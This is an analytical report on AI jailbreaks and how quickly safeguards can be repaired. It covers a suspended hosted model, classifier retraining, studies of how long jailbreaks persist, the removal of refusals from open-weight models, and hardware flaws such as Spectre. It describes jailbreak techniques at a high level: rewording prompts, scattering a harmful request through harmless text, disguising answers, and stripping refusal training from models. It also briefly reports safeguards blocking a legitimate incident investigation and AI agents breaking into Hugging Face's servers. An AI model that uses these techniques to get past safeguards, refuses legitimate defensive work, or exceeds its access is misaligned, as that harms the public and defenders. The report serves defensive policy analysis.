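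That argument is strong only if an easy jailbreak gives access to the dangerous abilities, and nobody has publicly shown that this one did. But the critics have a good point about the classifiers. Fable 5 refused to review code but agreed to repair it, even though both tasks involve finding the same flaws. The safeguards seem to have responded more to how the user described the task than to what the model would have to do. This mattered little for simple flaws, but if the safeguards failed in the same way for difficult ones, an attacker could get past them without much skill.

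The episode hardly tested Anthropic's reliance on monitoring. Anthropic credited the discovery to Amazon's researchers rather than to its own systems. Because they were doing research and not attacking anyone, this does not prove monitoring would have missed a criminal. After Pliny's claim, Anthropic said a wider review of recent usage had found no successful attempt to generate dangerous content, but Fable 5 had been public for only a few days.

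Some officials objected mainly to Anthropic's response. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had been "overly confident" and the government would not have acted if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing it as isolated. On this view, Anthropic reasonably expected jailbreaks but wrongly assumed that others would accept its judgement about which ones were minor.

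### The government's part

The government's intervention was the least expected part of the episode, though the evidence for this comes from Anthropic's side. Axios cites a source close to the company who said that it had told officials about the release several times and they had not objected. The Miami Herald cites a person close to the company who said that the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its deployment.

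The government has said little about its evidence. At a congressional hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model. S&P Global (2026) reports that he said assessment was CAISI's role and that the directive had not needed review by other departments. If Anthropic is right that CAISI considered even the original safeguards extraordinarily strong, it is unclear what in the evaluation justified restricting the model.

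One explanation is that the government judged the underlying model, whereas Anthropic judged the answers in Amazon's report. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not exceed the bar set by Mythos. If the government was judging the model itself, showing that weaker models could reproduce the results would not have answered its concern. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of Congress requested the underlying tests and asked whether the capability was unique.

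Politics may also have played a part. Kahn cites an Axios report in which an unnamed source suggested that Anthropic's choice of Moussouris, whom the administration saw as a "radical Democrat", had worsened tensions. Nobody has confirmed that this influenced the decision.

The legal basis was also unusual. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that under US law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country can count as an export. But that requires the "release" of the technology, and someone who uses Fable 5 receives answers without seeing its weights or source code. The government could reply that distillation lets users extract a model's abilities through its answers. The essay doubts this reply because regulators have not treated the mere possibility of extraction as a release in comparable cases. A company challenged the directive in court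 on 23 June.

The government was not an adversarial user. It did not jailbreak the model, and its order does not show that a safeguard failed. Anthropic could have imagined the government intervening, since it had already clashed with the administration over military uses of its models and had publicly supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases. But Anthropic seems not to have planned for an order that took effect within hours and depended on each user's nationality.

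Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they do not follow the administration's voluntary process for sharing models before release. A developer facing another order like the one in June could keep serving permitted customers only if it already knew who they were. Collecting proof of nationality from everyone would make that possible, but it would reduce privacy as much as other identity checks do.

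## How quickly can a hosted model be repaired, and does the repair hold?

Anthropic shut off Claude Fable 5 less than five hours after it received the US government's formal order on 12 June 2026. Eighteen days later, it announced a classifier that blocked the reported technique. A developer can change a hosted model almost immediately, but it takes longer to work out what to change and to check that the change does more good than harm.

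### The parts of the exposure window

The exposure window is the time from when a weakness becomes usable to when the fix reaches the systems in use. It is the sum of five periods:

exposure window = detection + diagnosis + building + testing + deployment

Suppose the developer takes 20 days to learn that the weakness exists, one day to work out why the safeguard fails, three days to build a repair, seven days to test it and one hour to deliver it to users. The weakness then remains unrepaired for about 31 days. Instant delivery would shorten that time by an hour, while halving the detection time would shorten it by ten days.

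Deployment is quick because users of a hosted model don't have to install anything. They get the new version with their next request, and they can't keep using the old one unless the developer continues to offer it.

Detection can take months if attackers keep a technique to themselves. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied 1,405 jailbreak prompts shared online between December 2022 and December 2023. One family of prompts took 142 days to spread from Discord, a chat platform with private groups, to the public forum Reddit. To avoid detection, its users had asked each other not to post the prompts publicly.

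Researchers who find a jailbreak may also struggle to tell the developer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced detailed guidance on a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, has found that developers listen to his organisation but dispute how serious a finding is and set their own timetable for fixing it. Both find jailbreaks as part of their work, so they would benefit from more open and better-paid reporting. They also point out that the public cannot see how quickly developers respond, which makes it hard to compare developers' exposure windows.

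After the suspension, Anthropic promised that a team would monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. It also said it would start deploying preliminary measures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it had confirmed their severity. These changes should shorten the time that attackers can use reported jailbreaks, but they do nothing about jailbreaks that attackers keep secret.

Testing is the other long step, because the developer has to check that the repair stops the attack without affecting harmless requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tested a redesign of its classifiers. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking it. Anthropic also ran it for a month as a shadow deployment, in which a classifier judges real traffic without blocking anything. A developer would probably test an urgent fix for a single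 jailbreak less thoroughly, and so would know less about its side effects.

### Repairs from fastest to slowest

**Withdrawing a feature or a whole model** takes hours. It also stops attacks that nobody has discovered yet, which no other repair does reliably. Microsoft took Tay offline after users turned it abusive. But withdrawal also cuts off every legitimate user, for more than two weeks in the case of Fable 5.

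A developer can start banning accounts as soon as it identifies them. In the GTG-1002 espionage case, the bans took about ten days. A ban stops one customer but leaves the model's weakness in place for everyone else, and the banned customer may return under another name.

**Changing instructions or filters** means rewriting the instructions the model receives with each conversation, or adding a fixed rule about what it may accept. Microsoft capped the length of Bing's sessions within days of reporting trouble with long ones. Such rules are quick to write because they involve no training, but they are crude and also block harmless uses.

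**Retraining a classifier** usually takes weeks. The 18 days for Fable 5's cyber classifier are an upper limit, since Anthropic did not say how long building it took. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that staff spent "several weeks" rewriting the rules for what the biology classifier should block, consulting experts inside and outside the company, producing new training data, retraining the classifier and checking that it still caught harmful requests.

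That update corrected false positives, not a jailbreak. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, in effect applying a crude repair before anyone found a weakness. It estimated that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. In the company's tests, the new classifier cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85 per cent. Until the update, people with ordinary medical questions got weaker answers, and even afterwards professional biologists could not use Fable 5 for much of their work.

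**Retraining the model** is the slowest repair. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) explains that retraining a leading model is so expensive and slow that its safety training is often months or more behind the latest jailbreaks. A separate classifier is smaller, so a developer can update it much more often. Retraining can make the model itself less likely to comply with an attack, but it may also change how it behaves on unrelated tasks, so the developer has more to test.

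Fortune (2025) reported that by 23 October 2025 people were already sharing successful prompt injections against ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with an AI agent that can act on web pages for the user. In December, OpenAI announced that it had shipped a newly trained model for the agent and stronger safeguards around the model. The update responded to a new class of attacks that OpenAI's own automated red-teaming had found, so the two months between these events don't measure how long a repair took.

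OpenAI has tried to make such updates routine. It trained an automated attacker that learns from its successes and failures, and it continually trains new versions of the agent on the attacks that still work, according to ITPro. OpenAI thus does much of the detection itself and may find a weakness before an attacker uses it. But it wrote that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as Fortune (2025) reported in December.

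### Why a jailbreak fix differs from a software patch

Suppose an attacker can take control of a program by entering a name longer than 100 characters, because a programmer forgot to check the length. Adding the check blocks every name that is too long, including those no attacker has tried. Software patches can miss related flaws, but the programmer can see which line changed and work out what else it affects.

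A jailbreak rarely depends on a single faulty line of code that the developer can correct. A classifier learns from examples to score each request, and it blocks requests that score above a threshold. To fix a miss, the developer adds examples of the new jailbreak to the training data and retrains the classifier. Similar requests should then score higher, but nobody can predict exactly which requests the classifier will treat as similar. It may still miss a reworded version of the jailbreak, and it may start blocking harmless requests that share some features with the jailbreak.

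Even a small rise in false positives affects many people. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's redesigned classifiers flagged 0.05 per cent of real traffic. Suppose a service with ten million requests a day starts at that rate, and a repair raises it to 0.15 per cent. The service would then block 15,000 requests a day instead of 5,000. If 50 of the additional 10,000 were harmful, the other 9,950 would be harmless, or about 200 for each harmful one.

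Heavy users would notice the increase in wrongful blocks most. If blocks were independent, the chance of at least one wrongful block a day would rise from about 10 per cent to about 26 per cent for someone who made 200 harmless requests a day.

Smaller increases are easy to miss in testing. If a repair raised the share of harmless requests blocked from 0.05 to 0.06 per cent, a test on 10,000 of them would produce six blocks on average instead of five, a difference indistinguishable from chance. On the live service, the same repair would block 1,000 more harmless requests a day, and ten such repairs would block 10,000 more. A shadow deployment can reveal such a change because it covers far more requests, but attackers can keep using the jailbreak until the deployment ends unless the developer restricts the service in the meantime.

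### Repairing a safeguard from a few examples

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a developer could compensate for imperfect safeguards by repairing them quickly. It gave each defence a few successful attacks from each of six jailbreak strategies. It then measured how well the defence stopped new attacks that used the same strategies, how well it stopped attacks that used unseen variants, and how often it refused harmless requests.

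All five defences tested used a language model to generate many similar attacks from the few observed, about 1,000 for each strategy. The best defence used these to retrain a classifier that checks requests before the model answers. Given one example of each strategy, this defence reduced the success rate of attacks of the same kind by 99.6 per cent, averaged across three models, and that of unfamiliar variants by 93.6 per cent.

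The difference between those figures matters when attackers can try again. If a variant worked half the time before the repair, a reduction of 93.6 per cent would leave it working about 3 per cent of the time. An attacker who made 20 independent attempts would then have a nearly even chance of succeeding at least once. That chance would be about 4 per cent for attacks of the same kind as the example.

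One defence used a language model to write fixed text-matching rules. After a single example, these rules cut the success of familiar attacks by a factor of more than 15, but they lost much more of their effect on unfamiliar variants than the retrained classifier did.

The experiment also began after the hardest part of the exposure window, because Peng and colleagues assumed that the developer could recognise a successful jailbreak. They did not test attackers who studied the repaired system and adapted to it. They warned that rapid response may be inadequate if a single answer can cause great harm, because the developer learns of the weakness only after somebody has used it. Rapid response suits misuse that requires long interaction, since the repair may arrive before the attacker has finished.

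The best defence caused only a minimal rise in refusals of harmless requests. But the researchers had retrained the classifier using requests from the same collection as these test requests, which they acknowledge probably explains part of the result. A service whose customers ask different questions might see more false positives.

Piet and colleagues studied a longer period, February to December 2023, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests. They trained a detector on the first month's data and left it unchanged. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2 to 5.5 per cent over the next nine months.

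A detector retrained every week on its own labels for the previous week's requests caught 99.7 per cent of jailbreaks, compared with 95.8 per cent for the unchanged detector. Both wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of harmless requests. Having people label all the new data brought no further improvement. Retraining on the detector's own labels worked because most new jailbreaks resembled old ones closely enough for the previous week's detector to recognise them.

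On two families of computer-generated attacks that were absent from its training data, the detector caught only 10 and 14 per cent of the prompts that had produced harmful answers. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) used a similar test, withholding one type of jailbreak at a time from training, and found that detection varied between types.

Piet and colleagues built a second system to detect unfamiliar attacks by their effects. When a prompt produces a harmful answer, the system separates the suspected jailbreak from the question and tests whether the jailbreak also gets the model to answer other harmful questions. The system caught 51 and 79 per cent of the successful attacks from the two families, but it wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless requests. On a service with ten million requests a day, that would mean 100,000 false alarms daily. The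 system could help analysts find new techniques, but they would need some way to sort the alarms first.

### How long known jailbreaks kept working

Developers were slow to close some known jailbreaks in 2023. Five of the prompts that Shen and colleagues collected succeeded about 95 per cent of the time against both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for more than 240 days. A prompt can stay online after it stops working, so the researchers also tested prompts from the 11 largest families on three dated versions of GPT-3.5.

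| Version of GPT-3.5 | Average success rate | Success rate of the best prompt |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 68.5 per cent | 99.8 per cent |
| June 2023 | 67.1 per cent | 99.7 per cent |
| November 2023 | 10.3 per cent | 47.7 per cent |

The June version was almost no better, so prompts that worked in March probably kept working for months. OpenAI may have blocked some of them in ChatGPT itself with separate filters, which this test would not have detected.

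Most of the prompts failed against the November version, but the repair seems to have blocked specific prompts rather than harmful questions. The model refused even a simple sum when it came with one of the blocked prompts. It also answered about 42 per cent of the forbidden questions when the researchers asked them without a jailbreak, far more than when they added a known one. Many of these were questions the model often answered anyway, on subjects such as legal advice or political lobbying.

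Small changes in wording undid much of the repair. When the researchers altered 5 per cent of the words in the most effective prompts, the best success rate rose from 47.7 to 77.8 per cent, and altering 10 per cent raised it to 85.7 per cent. They typically needed fewer than ten attempts to do better than the original wording.

These results are for models from 2023, and the best current safeguards are much stronger. But in July 2026, FAR.AI still found many universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro by combining techniques that were mostly public already. Known jailbreaks therefore persist partly because some developers have not blocked them, though others have shown that it can be done.

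### Closing a technique and closing a class

Google has said that it does not consider disclosure programmes the right solution for jailbreaks, because fixing jailbreaks requires "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. The experiments support their view when the jailbreaks in a class are similar, such as rewordings of one strategy. The results support Google's view more when a new attack exploits something the classifier had no access to.

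Cunningham and colleagues describe two weaknesses in Anthropic's earlier classifiers, one of which checked requests and the other replies. Some attackers scattered a harmful request through harmless material, so the request classifier did not recognise it. Others had the model disguise its answer in terms that made sense only alongside the request, which the reply classifier never saw. Anthropic could have trained the reply classifier on examples of each disguise, but attackers could have invented new ones.

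The company instead replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the reply together with the request. This gave the new classifier information the old pair had lacked, so it could recognise disguises missing from its training data. The first version needed about 50 per cent more computing power than the old pair. Anthropic then reduced the computing power needed by running a simpler check on all traffic and sending only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. In the final design, the first check is a probe, a simple calculation on the model's internal activity.

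In the table below, a serious jailbreak is one that got the model to answer at least six of eight weapons-related questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model gave.

| Design | Serious jailbreaks found | Real traffic refused | Computing cost compared with the old pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and replies | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073 per cent | 100 per cent |
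| One classifier for both together | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038 per cent | 150 per cent |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036 per cent | 28 per cent |
| Probe, then a classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050 per cent | 3.5 per cent |

There were too few jailbreaks to rank the newer designs. Even if the final design were no better than the old pair, testers would have found at most one serious jailbreak about 12 per cent of the time. The three newer designs together had eight in about 993,000 attempts, which is better evidence that reading both sides of the exchange helps. The comparison is not exact, because the tests used different questions and the designs protected different models. All the researchers work for Anthropic.

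The redesign also avoided the usual increase in false positives. The final system refused 0.05 per cent of requests, compared with 0.073 per cent for the later version of the old pair, probably because seeing the whole exchange helps a classifier recognise harmless requests as well as harmful ones. Anthropic compares the 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent it reported for the original system in 2025, but most of that improvement came before the redesign.

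Attacks that get around such classifiers can also make the model less useful. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74 per cent to 32 per cent with one of the earlier attacks and to 49 per cent with another. The gap worried Cunningham and colleagues because it suggests that attackers could find other attacks that do less damage to the answers.

Expert testers outside the bounty programme still found universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Nobody found one for the final version in the reported tests. If someone does, Anthropic can retrain the classifier to block that technique, but it will need to understand why the attack succeeded to tell whether retraining is enough.

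## What can a developer do once model weights are in users' hands?

Anthropic could shut off Claude Fable 5 within hours because the model ran on servers its users did not control. Meta could not do the same with Llama, its family of open-weight models, because the copies run on other people's machines. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a better version, but nobody has to install it, and the old one keeps working. The developer also can't change the copies it has already released, although anyone who has one can do so easily.

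### Which safeguards survive a download

Classifiers and account monitoring run separately from the model, so a user who downloads the weights can leave them out. The developer also has no account to ban and no records to search. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, from October 2026, points out that Anthropic discovered people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development partly because it oversees its own system.

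Refusal training is part of the weights, so it comes with the download, but users can remove it. In May 2026 the Financial Times stripped the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, using publicly available software and no specialist hardware, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). The software's creator said he had done the same to a new Google model within 90 minutes of its release.

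Most people don't need to alter a model themselves, because others share altered ones. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, listed more than 6,000 models altered by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024. By October, CBS News found more than 8,000.

Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, tested one small Llama model before and after it was altered. On a test of whether it refused requests from a would-be terrorist, the model's score fell from 97 out of 100 to about 3. Unaltered open-weight models did about as well as hosted ones, so a good score for the released version is little guide to how the altered versions people can download a week later will behave. The test did not measure whether anyone could act on the answers. Apart from one extremist chatbot, the group found no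 evidence of terrorists using the models, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*.

After a developer publishes a repaired version of a model, each old copy keeps the weakness until its user replaces it. If 95 per cent of users switch within a month, the other 5 per cent will probably include nearly everyone the repair was meant to stop, since an attacker who relies on the weakness has no reason to give it up.

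Reporting a jailbreak is also less useful once users have the weights. The security firm Mindgard spent a week getting Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2.6 to produce information about chemical weapons and terrorist attacks, then alerted the company. Moonshot had not replied when CBS News published its account. Even an immediate fix would have covered only Moonshot's own service and the users who chose to download a new version.

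### A licence that barred military use

A developer can attach legal conditions to the weights. Meta's terms for Llama prohibited uses including "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". But *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), a Reuters article published that November, reported that researchers linked to China's military had adapted an early version of Llama. Six researchers had described the resulting model, ChatBIT, in a June paper. They intended it for gathering and processing military intelligence. Two of their three institutions belonged to the People's Liberation Army's leading research body.

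Meta told Reuters that any use of its models by the Chinese military was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". But anyone could download the models, so Meta had few ways of enforcing that policy, even against the researchers, who had put their names on the paper.

It is unclear how much the Chinese military gained. Reuters could not confirm ChatBIT's capabilities, and the researchers did not say in their paper whether anyone had put it into service. They had used only 100,000 records of military dialogue, which Joelle Pineau, a Meta vice president, called "a drop in the ocean" compared with the data used to train most models. She had an interest in playing down the case, but 100,000 records is very little. Reuters also found another paper, by two researchers at a Chinese aviation company, about using Llama for electronic warfare.

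Meta then opened Llama to US defence and national security agencies and their contractors, as Clegg (2024) announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*. NDTV described this as an exception to the ban on military use. Engadget's *Meta opens its Llama AI models to government agencies for national security* cites a Bloomberg report that Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand got similar access. Meta announced a further programme for allies in *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (2025).

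Clegg did not mention ChatBIT, so the policy may not have been a response to it. He argued that China and other competitors were developing open models anyway, and that American ones should become the global standard. Still, the ban had mainly restrained people who were willing to obey it. A contractor such as Lockheed Martin could not use Llama for military work without breaking the rules until Meta made an exception, but the Chinese researchers had gone ahead without one.

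### Testing gpt-oss as an attacker would

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025, it stopped assuming that users would run the models as trained. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) retrained the larger gpt-oss model to be as dangerous as they could make it. Other developers had estimated the risk of open-weight models by measuring how often the released version refused unsafe requests.

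The researchers assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model adjusts its behaviour to earn rewards. Rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests reduced refusals to nearly zero and preserved its general abilities. They then trained it to answer biology questions with the help of a web browser and to solve hacking exercises.

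According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI wanted to know whether attackers could raise the model to "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. It also wanted to know whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could already do in biology.

Retraining made the model much better at many of the biology tests, partly because it no longer refused to answer. But it did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had rated below High, on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests. On the remaining test, it scored one point higher than o3. In separate tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek's open-weight model R1.

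On the professional hacking exercises, retraining produced a gain small enough to be due to chance. None of the models could complete the simulated attacks on whole networks without hints. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that the retrained model did not reach the High level in either field, and the company released gpt-oss.

The tests may have understated what an attacker could achieve. Wallace and colleagues used small training sets and simple tools, and did not restore the dangerous documents that OpenAI had removed from the original training data. An attacker with better methods in 2027 could still use the 2025 weights. But the researchers did not retrain the competing open-weight models, so they probably also underestimated what attackers could already do without gpt-oss.

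Comparing each release with existing models can also hide a gradual rise in risk. Suppose ten open-weight models come out in succession, each scoring two points higher than the best model before it. Every developer could truthfully say that its own model added little, although the best score would have risen by 20 points. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend considering the absolute level of risk too.

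Few other developers seem to have followed OpenAI's example. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), a review published a year later, gpt-oss appears to be the only leading open-weight model whose developer has reported retraining it adversarially before release.

### Attempts to make safeguards last

OpenAI measured what would happen if users removed the safeguards, but other researchers have tried to prevent their removal. In August 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues introduced tamper-resistant training, which simulates attacks on a model's weights during training. It is meant to make safeguards survive further training by an attacker.

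Later tests weakened that claim. Qi and colleagues (December 2024) and Che and colleagues (February 2025) found that the method resisted retraining poorly and made the model less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) summarises these results and reports that attackers could consistently undo the existing methods within several hundred training steps. A step is one adjustment of the weights after the model processes a small batch of text.

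This is likely because safety training at the end of development changes how a model uses its knowledge without erasing it. O'Brien and colleagues tested a related method, circuit breaking, which is meant to scramble the model's internal processing of dangerous topics. It quickly stopped working after they trained the model on ordinary Wikipedia text. An attacker could therefore remove this safeguard without any dangerous material, and a company that trained the model on its own documents might remove it by accident.

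Researchers had also assumed too narrow a range of attacks. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) argue in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that recent defences assume attackers must teach a model harmful behaviour through further training, when the model already has much of the harmful knowledge. Using simple, well-known attacks that needed no such training, they raised the success rate against protected models from below 10 per cent to between 16 and 96 per cent.

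Defences have been hard to compare because each paper used its own attacks, threat model and measurements. *TamperBench* (2026) provides a common set of tests and applies them to 21 open-weight models, using nine kinds of tampering.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

An attacker may find it harder to recover knowledge that the model never had. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove documents related to biological weapons. A program flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list. The stricter filter removed every flagged document, 8 to 9 per cent of the total. In the other version, a classifier checked some of the flagged documents, and those it classed as harmless were kept. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computing needed for training.

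The filtered models did no better than chance on one set of questions about biology relevant to weapons, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. When the researchers then trained the models on scientific papers about the missing subjects, the filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of this training, more than ten times as much as the earlier methods.

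The attack was still cheap. Each run took about 17 hours on two processors, or about $100 at $3 an hour per processor. The attacker in OpenAI's threat model could spend at least 10,000 times as much, though retraining a model as large as gpt-oss would also cost more. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train for longer at little extra cost, but they expect good training material to be harder to get. They took theirs from a fairly harmless collection of datasets and tests that cost more than $200,000 to produce. An attacker would need experts who could recognise and assemble truly dangerous material.

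Filtering failed to protect the models when the researchers put the missing information in the prompt. Given the summary of a relevant paper, the filtered models could answer questions about it. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the missing information.

The researchers point out that someone who can find the right document could also read it without the model. That is reassuring if the attacker is an expert, but a novice may need the model to explain the document or connect it with others. The experiment did not test this kind of help, since it used small models and multiple-choice questions whose answers were easy to find in the text.

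OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss less strictly and got a less encouraging result. It removed some dangerous material and roughly halved several other sets of biology data, but the model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a similar hosted model whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. Halving may not be enough, because a fact that appears in 1,000 documents will still appear in about 500.

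Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise scientific knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing abusive text. It would probably be hard to use against hacking too. When gpt-oss failed at hacking exercises, the cause was usually a general weakness such as poor time management, not a lack of specialist knowledge. A developer could hardly filter out the planning and programming skills that a hacker needs without making the model worse at ordinary work.

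Developers have to choose what to filter before they train the model. If they discover a new danger after release, they have to train another model without the relevant material, and the first one stays in circulation.

### The case for releasing weights anyway

Many companies accept these risks because they think the benefits are greater. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter dated 24 July and signed by Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and many others, acknowledges that developers cannot control weights after releasing them and that altered versions are hard to trace or reverse. The signatories argue that more people can examine an open-weight model and find its flaws, that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that customers should not have to depend on one supplier.

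Hugging Face's experience supports the argument about defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into its servers, Hugging Face tried to investigate with hosted models, including Claude Opus and Fable. According to CBS News, the models' safeguards misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face used open-weight models instead. Wrongful blocks are a serious problem when they stop the victim of an attack from investigating it.

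The suspension of Fable 5 also supports the argument about suppliers, since nobody else can switch off a model that a customer runs on its own machines. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, says the clearest reason for open models is to prevent a few companies from holding too much power (*Media Monitor*, 2026, summarising an MIT Technology Review article).

The letter's argument from scrutiny is weaker. It compares open weights with open-source software, which outsiders can inspect and repair. But someone who runs software with a security flaw is usually the potential victim and so has a reason to install the repair, whereas someone who runs a model with weak safeguards may be the attacker. Outside researchers can help the developer make the next model safer, but their discoveries don't fix the copies that attackers already have.

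Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejected the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, writing that it was "at least as likely" that "the opposite will be true". Both sides have money at stake, since Anthropic sells access to hosted models and many of the signatories sell chips or computing services to people who run open-weight ones.

Some developers of open-weight models also do little to prevent misuse. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that when AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, tested Moonshot's newer model Kimi K3, its safeguards did not block exploit development or offensive hacking. An attacker would not have needed to remove the safeguards to use the model for these tasks.

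### How long a hosted model's safeguards matter

A hosted model's safeguards can keep a new ability from attackers only until a comparable open-weight model is released, because attackers can then switch to it.

In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the frontier on average since January. The estimate used an index that combines many tests of general ability. An earlier Epoch AI estimate had put the lag at three months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, measured hacking ability separately. In October, Epoch AI reported in *Open-weight models* a longer lag for a newer model on its own index of cyber ability.

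| Source | Ability measured | Open-weight models | Lag behind the best hosted models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Best available since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| AISI, for most of 2025 | Cyber | Best available at the time | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

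The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The newsletter Interconnects argues that standardised tests give an incomplete picture of both open and closed models because they use simple setups instead of the programming tools that developers train their models to use. The figures are therefore too uncertain to show whether the lag grew between July and October.

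Fable 5 came out in June 2026. An open-weight model of similar ability would arrive in early October if the lag is four months, or in January 2027 if it is seven. If the public tests understate the gap by a factor of two, the four-month lag becomes eight months and the date would move to February. These dates apply average lags to a single model, and some abilities spread sooner, as Kimi K2.7's success with the flaws in Amazon's report showed.

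Open-weight models still lag behind each new hosted model, and defenders can use that time to find and repair flaws in their own systems. If a hospital needs six months to replace vulnerable software and the lag is four months, attackers with an open-weight model have two months to exploit it. AISI warns that the shrinking lag leaves defenders less time to prepare, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

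A shorter lag also makes slow repairs to hosted models more harmful, because attackers can use a jailbreak for a larger share of the lag. If a jailbreak gives them access to a new ability for one month, that is a quarter of a four-month lag but only a tenth of a ten-month lag.

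## Why does hardware take longer to fix than software?

Open-weight models are hard to repair because their users control the copies. Buyers also control their chips, and nobody can change a chip's circuits after it leaves the factory. If the flaw is in the circuits, the maker can only offer a software workaround or sell a new chip.

### The layers of a repair

Engineers can try to fix a flaw at several levels of a machine.

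| Layer | What it is | How a fix reaches machines already sold |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | Software through which the operating system controls a chip | The owner downloads it |
| Firmware and microcode | Firmware is code stored on a device that starts and controls it. Microcode is the low-level code that determines how a processor carries out commands | The owner installs it, usually with a restart |
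| Board | The circuit board, with its memory modules and connectors | A technician replaces or alters the part |
| Silicon | The circuits of the chip itself | It can't, so the owner has to buy a new chip |

A driver or microcode update is much quicker to release than a new chip, but it often avoids the flaw instead of removing it. The update may switch off the faulty feature or add a check every time the processor uses it, and either can slow the machine down. A microcode update can change only the functions the designers left adjustable.

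Several companies may have to act before a microcode update reaches a machine. The chip maker writes it, the computer maker or operating-system company tests it and adds it to its own updates, and the owner decides when to restart. The machine stays vulnerable until all of them have acted. A hospital that can't easily take a scanner out of service may postpone the restart for months.

Attackers can also target the update process. A processor should accept only microcode signed by its maker. According to a timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk, Google found in February 2025 that AMD's processors used an insecure method to check the signature, so an attacker could load malicious microcode.

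### Spectre and Meltdown

Spectre and Meltdown are the best-known flaws in silicon. Modern processors save time by predicting which instructions will come next and starting them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the result, but the discarded work leaves traces from which a malicious program can infer passwords and other secrets. Spectre affected processors from Intel, AMD and Arm, while Meltdown mainly affected Intel's.

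| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2017 | Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, privately reports Spectre to the three companies |
| 3 January 2018 | The flaws become public, and operating-system companies release patches around this date |
| 22 January 2018 | Intel advises customers to stop installing its new microcode because some machines restart unexpectedly |
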